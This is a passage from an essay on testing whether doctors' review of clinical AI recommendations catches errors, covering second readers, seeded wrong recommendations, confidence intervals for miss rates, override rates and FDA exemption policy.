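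Tools that organize the evidence may also free up time for checking. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists and junior clinicians used AICare, a program that lets them explore the reasons for its predictions. They reported less mental workload than without it, and the senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticizing its output. This extra effort is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the clinicians caught.

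Developers can easily show where the software lacks information, and the FDA already recommends that they flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. A note that the latest kidney result is 11 months old gives the pharmacist something specific to look up. A general confidence figure is less helpful. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI's confidence was low did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

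A confidence figure can help only if it is usually lower when the software's recommendation is wrong. If 70% of the errors fell among the 20% of recommendations with the lowest confidence, a hospital could have doctors check those thoroughly. Doctors would then give even less attention to the other recommendations, which contain the remaining 30% of errors, so the hospital would also need to have them check a sample of those.

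### Protected time and a second reader

None of these trials varied how much time doctors had, so the case for protected time rests mostly on arithmetic. Checking 60 recommendations for four minutes each would take half a doctor's working day. If only six of them could seriously harm a patient, the protected time needed for those six would be 24 minutes.

Incentives also affect how often people catch errors. In the maze experiments, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Hospitals do not need to pay doctors for each error they catch, but rewarding only speed gives doctors a reason not to look for errors.

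A second reader is the most expensive measure and may achieve little. In the earlier example of software that gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, one reviewer who misses 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the right recommendations leaves 48 wrong decisions. If two such reviewers work independently and either can overturn a recommendation, they miss only nine errors but overturn about 36 right recommendations. That leaves 45 wrong decisions, three fewer than with one reviewer, for twice the work. In practice, both would probably miss some of the same difficult errors, which would reduce the gain further.

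A third person who settles disagreements can avoid many of the false overrides, but this adds more work. In the breast-screening trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced the second of two radiologists. This arrangement found about as many cancers with half the independent human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

Second readers seem more willing to disagree with software than with colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen, and the second readers' higher rate of correction did not make up for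 the extra errors.

### From usability tests to expert panels

In its guidance, the FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about reviewers when it says that some developers may need usability testing, but it does not describe a test or define a passing result. An ordinary usability test might check whether doctors can find the validation results and explain them correctly, but doctors could easily pass it and still accept every wrong recommendation.

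Evans and Ossorio proposed that a panel of doctors judge whether software's output makes sense. This would be a better test if the doctors had to pick out the wrong recommendations from a mix of right and wrong ones.

A panel need not cost much. In the recent study *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten primary care clinicians each received $1,000 to review 80 patient visits, or $12.50 per visit. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from the original clinician or one of two AI models. They marked the items they disagreed with and anything missing.

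That panel was set up to judge the recommendations. The organizers could also use it to judge the reviewers if they knew which recommendations were wrong. Even then, panel members know that their job is to criticize, and they have no patients waiting, so they may catch errors that they would miss in practice. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, because it suggests that doctors can't find the errors even under these conditions.

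Simulations come closer to practice. In the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, the simulated patients answered only what the doctors asked, so the doctors had to gather the evidence themselves while the software made suggestions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation with 38 intensive care doctors that took each of them about an hour. A developer could run either kind of test before release and deliberately include wrong recommendations.

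### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong recommendation placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and, after the screener responds, displays a message that the object was not real. Supervisors learn how often each screener notices the inserted objects, and screeners practice finding objects they would otherwise almost never see.

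The practice is spreading to automated decisions. *Human review*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests that organizations consider "mystery shopping" exercises, in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information. It also says they should log reviewers' decisions and test the review process on a sample.

Seeding errors to test reviewers is harder to justify ethically in medicine than in airport screening. Nobody gets hurt if a screener misses a fake image of a gun, but if a doctor accepts a seeded wrong dose for a real patient, a nurse may give it. The hospital could program its system to cancel the order, but the cancellation could fail, or the doctor could tell the patient about the new dose before the order is canceled. Patients also have not agreed to take part in the test. I don't think a hospital should seed errors into a current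 patient's care when safer methods are available.

One safer method is to use old cases. For *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, researchers in spring 2024 put CT scans from 2019 and 2020 back into the daily workload of the junior radiologists who had first read them. At least three years had passed, so the radiologists were unlikely to remember the scans. The study compared ways of reading scans and did not plant errors, but a hospital could add wrong recommendations to old cases and return them to the workload in the same way. It could also create fictional patients, as long as nobody could order real drugs or tests for them.

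Staff should know that the hospital uses seeded cases, but not which ones. The hospital should reveal each one soon after the doctor's decision, so that she learns from it and does not spend time on follow-up. It should use the results to judge the software and the working conditions before it judges individuals. Doctors who expect punishment for each miss will start overturning any recommendation that looks slightly unusual.

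The choice of seeded errors matters as much as their number. Misplaced decimal points are easy to catch and would make any review look good. The best errors to use are the software's own mistakes in validation, including cases where it failed to mention something important. They should also be rare. In a 2005 laboratory study led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong will probably make reviewers look more alert than they are.

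### Eighteen misses out of 60

Suppose 12 doctors each review 60 recommendations a day, and their hospital seeds errors in 1% of them. In a little over eight working days, the doctors will have reviewed 60 seeded errors. If they accept 18 of those, the estimated miss rate is 30%.

Another 60 errors might have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

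√(0.30 × 0.70 / 60) ≈ 0.059

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 18% to 42%. If the hospital repeated the test many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true miss rate. The test can rule out a miss rate of 5% or 80%, but it can't distinguish 25% from 35%. The hospital would need about 320 seeded errors to narrow the interval to five percentage points on either side.

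The calculation treats the 60 results as independent, but each doctor reviewed five errors, so the interval for doctors in general should be wider than 18% to 42%. Suppose two of the doctors missed all five of theirs. The other ten then missed eight out of 50, or 16%. In that case, the hospital should find out how those two doctors' work differs before it blames the software.

The hospital must also count false overrides. Suppose a panel reviews a random sample of ordinary recommendations from the same days, without knowing what the doctors decided, and confirms that 540 were right. The doctors had overturned 16 of these, a false override rate of 3% (interval about 1.5% to 4.4%). Their review meets the working definition because they rejected 70% of wrong recommendations and only 3% of right ones.

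Whether it helps patients depends on how often the software is really wrong. The hospital chose how many errors to seed, so the software's real error rate has to come from the panel or a validation study. The table assumes that doctors who reject a wrong recommendation choose the right answer instead.

| Real error rate | Wrong per 1,000 without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong after review |
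|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 56 | 27 | 51 |
| 3% | 30 | 21 | 29 | 38 |

At an error rate of 8%, review helps even if the true miss rate and false override rate are both at the bad end of their intervals. At 3%, the best estimate is that review does slight harm, but the intervals are wide enough that it could help. The hospital would need a larger test to find out.

### What an override rate leaves out

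Hospitals can usually get an override rate from their records without running any test, so they may be tempted to use it as a measure of review. Three clinics could each overturn 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%, with very different results:

| Clinic | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
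| South | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| West | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

North's doctors review very well. South's doctors never make a bad override but miss 80% of the errors. West's patients would be better off if their doctors never overrode the software. A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a high one could mean careful review or stubbornness. Evans and Ossorio point out that whether an override is good depends on what the software is for, how well validated it is, and how much the doctor knows about the specialty.

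An override log becomes useful when someone checks a sample of its decisions, including the recommendations that doctors accepted. Checking only the overrides would show how many were mistaken, but it would not reveal any errors that doctors failed to catch.

### When a tool fails the test

The hospital or regulator should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. The right response then depends on why reviewers failed.

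If reviewers had the evidence but did not notice that it conflicted with the recommendation, the developer can redesign the display and repeat the test with new errors. If some groups of reviewers did well and others badly, it may be enough to narrow the program's intended use. For example, if a wound care program passes with specially trained nurses but fails with general staff, the developer could limit its intended users to those nurses. The developer could also exclude patients for whom reviewers cannot detect the program's errors, such as those with kidney disease.

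If reviewers still miss most dangerous errors after a redesign, their review is not providing the protection that justified the exemption, and the FDA should regulate the software as a device. This would not happen automatically under current law, because the fourth condition sets no limit on the share of errors reviewers may miss. The agency could use the result as evidence that the developer's stated intent is not credible. If the missed errors were harmful enough, it could also order the software back under regulation. Making a successful test a requirement for the exemption would probably take an act of Congress.

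Reviewers can also fail by overturning too many good recommendations. When this happens, the software may be accurate enough for doctors to follow in most cases, and more skepticism would hurt patients. This is also a reason to regulate the software as a device, since patients would depend on its accuracy and someone should verify it before sale.

Individual reviewers cannot detect some failures. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI was getting worse, even when it was wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such a decline, because they can monitor results across many patients.

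### Cost, gaming and reviewers who know about the test

The test in the example is fairly cheap. At four minutes each, the 60 seeded cases take four hours of doctors' time in total. A panel review of 600 ordinary recommendations at $12.50 each would cost $7,500, plus the cost of preparing the cases. Small clinics could pool their results. Developers of simple, low-risk programs could reasonably object to doing as much testing as everyone else, so software that only applies a published guideline could face a much lighter test or none. Testing opaque models would cost more over time because developers would have to repeat the test after major updates.

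A more serious problem is that a developer could game the test by choosing obvious errors, recruiting unusually careful reviewers, or running five tests and publishing the best one. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the errors and the hospitals, and the developer should publicly register its plan before starting. Researchers already register their plans. *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), for example, registered a plan to give some doctors AI recommendations with deliberate errors and have the answers scored by people who did not know which doctors had received them. Counting false overrides prevents a developer from passing by training reviewers to reject almost everything during the test.

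People behave differently when they know they are being tested, and I find this objection the hardest to answer. Doctors who expect seeded errors will probably check more carefully and miss fewer of them than they normally would. If they still fail, that is strong evidence against the tool. A pass is weaker evidence, but the hospital can compare how long doctors spend on each recommendation during the test and in other months. If the time drops from 40 seconds to 10 once the test ends, the hospital should not assume that the result still holds.

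A hospital can largely avoid this problem by running the test permanently. If it seeds a few errors every month, the extra care they encourage becomes part of normal working conditions.
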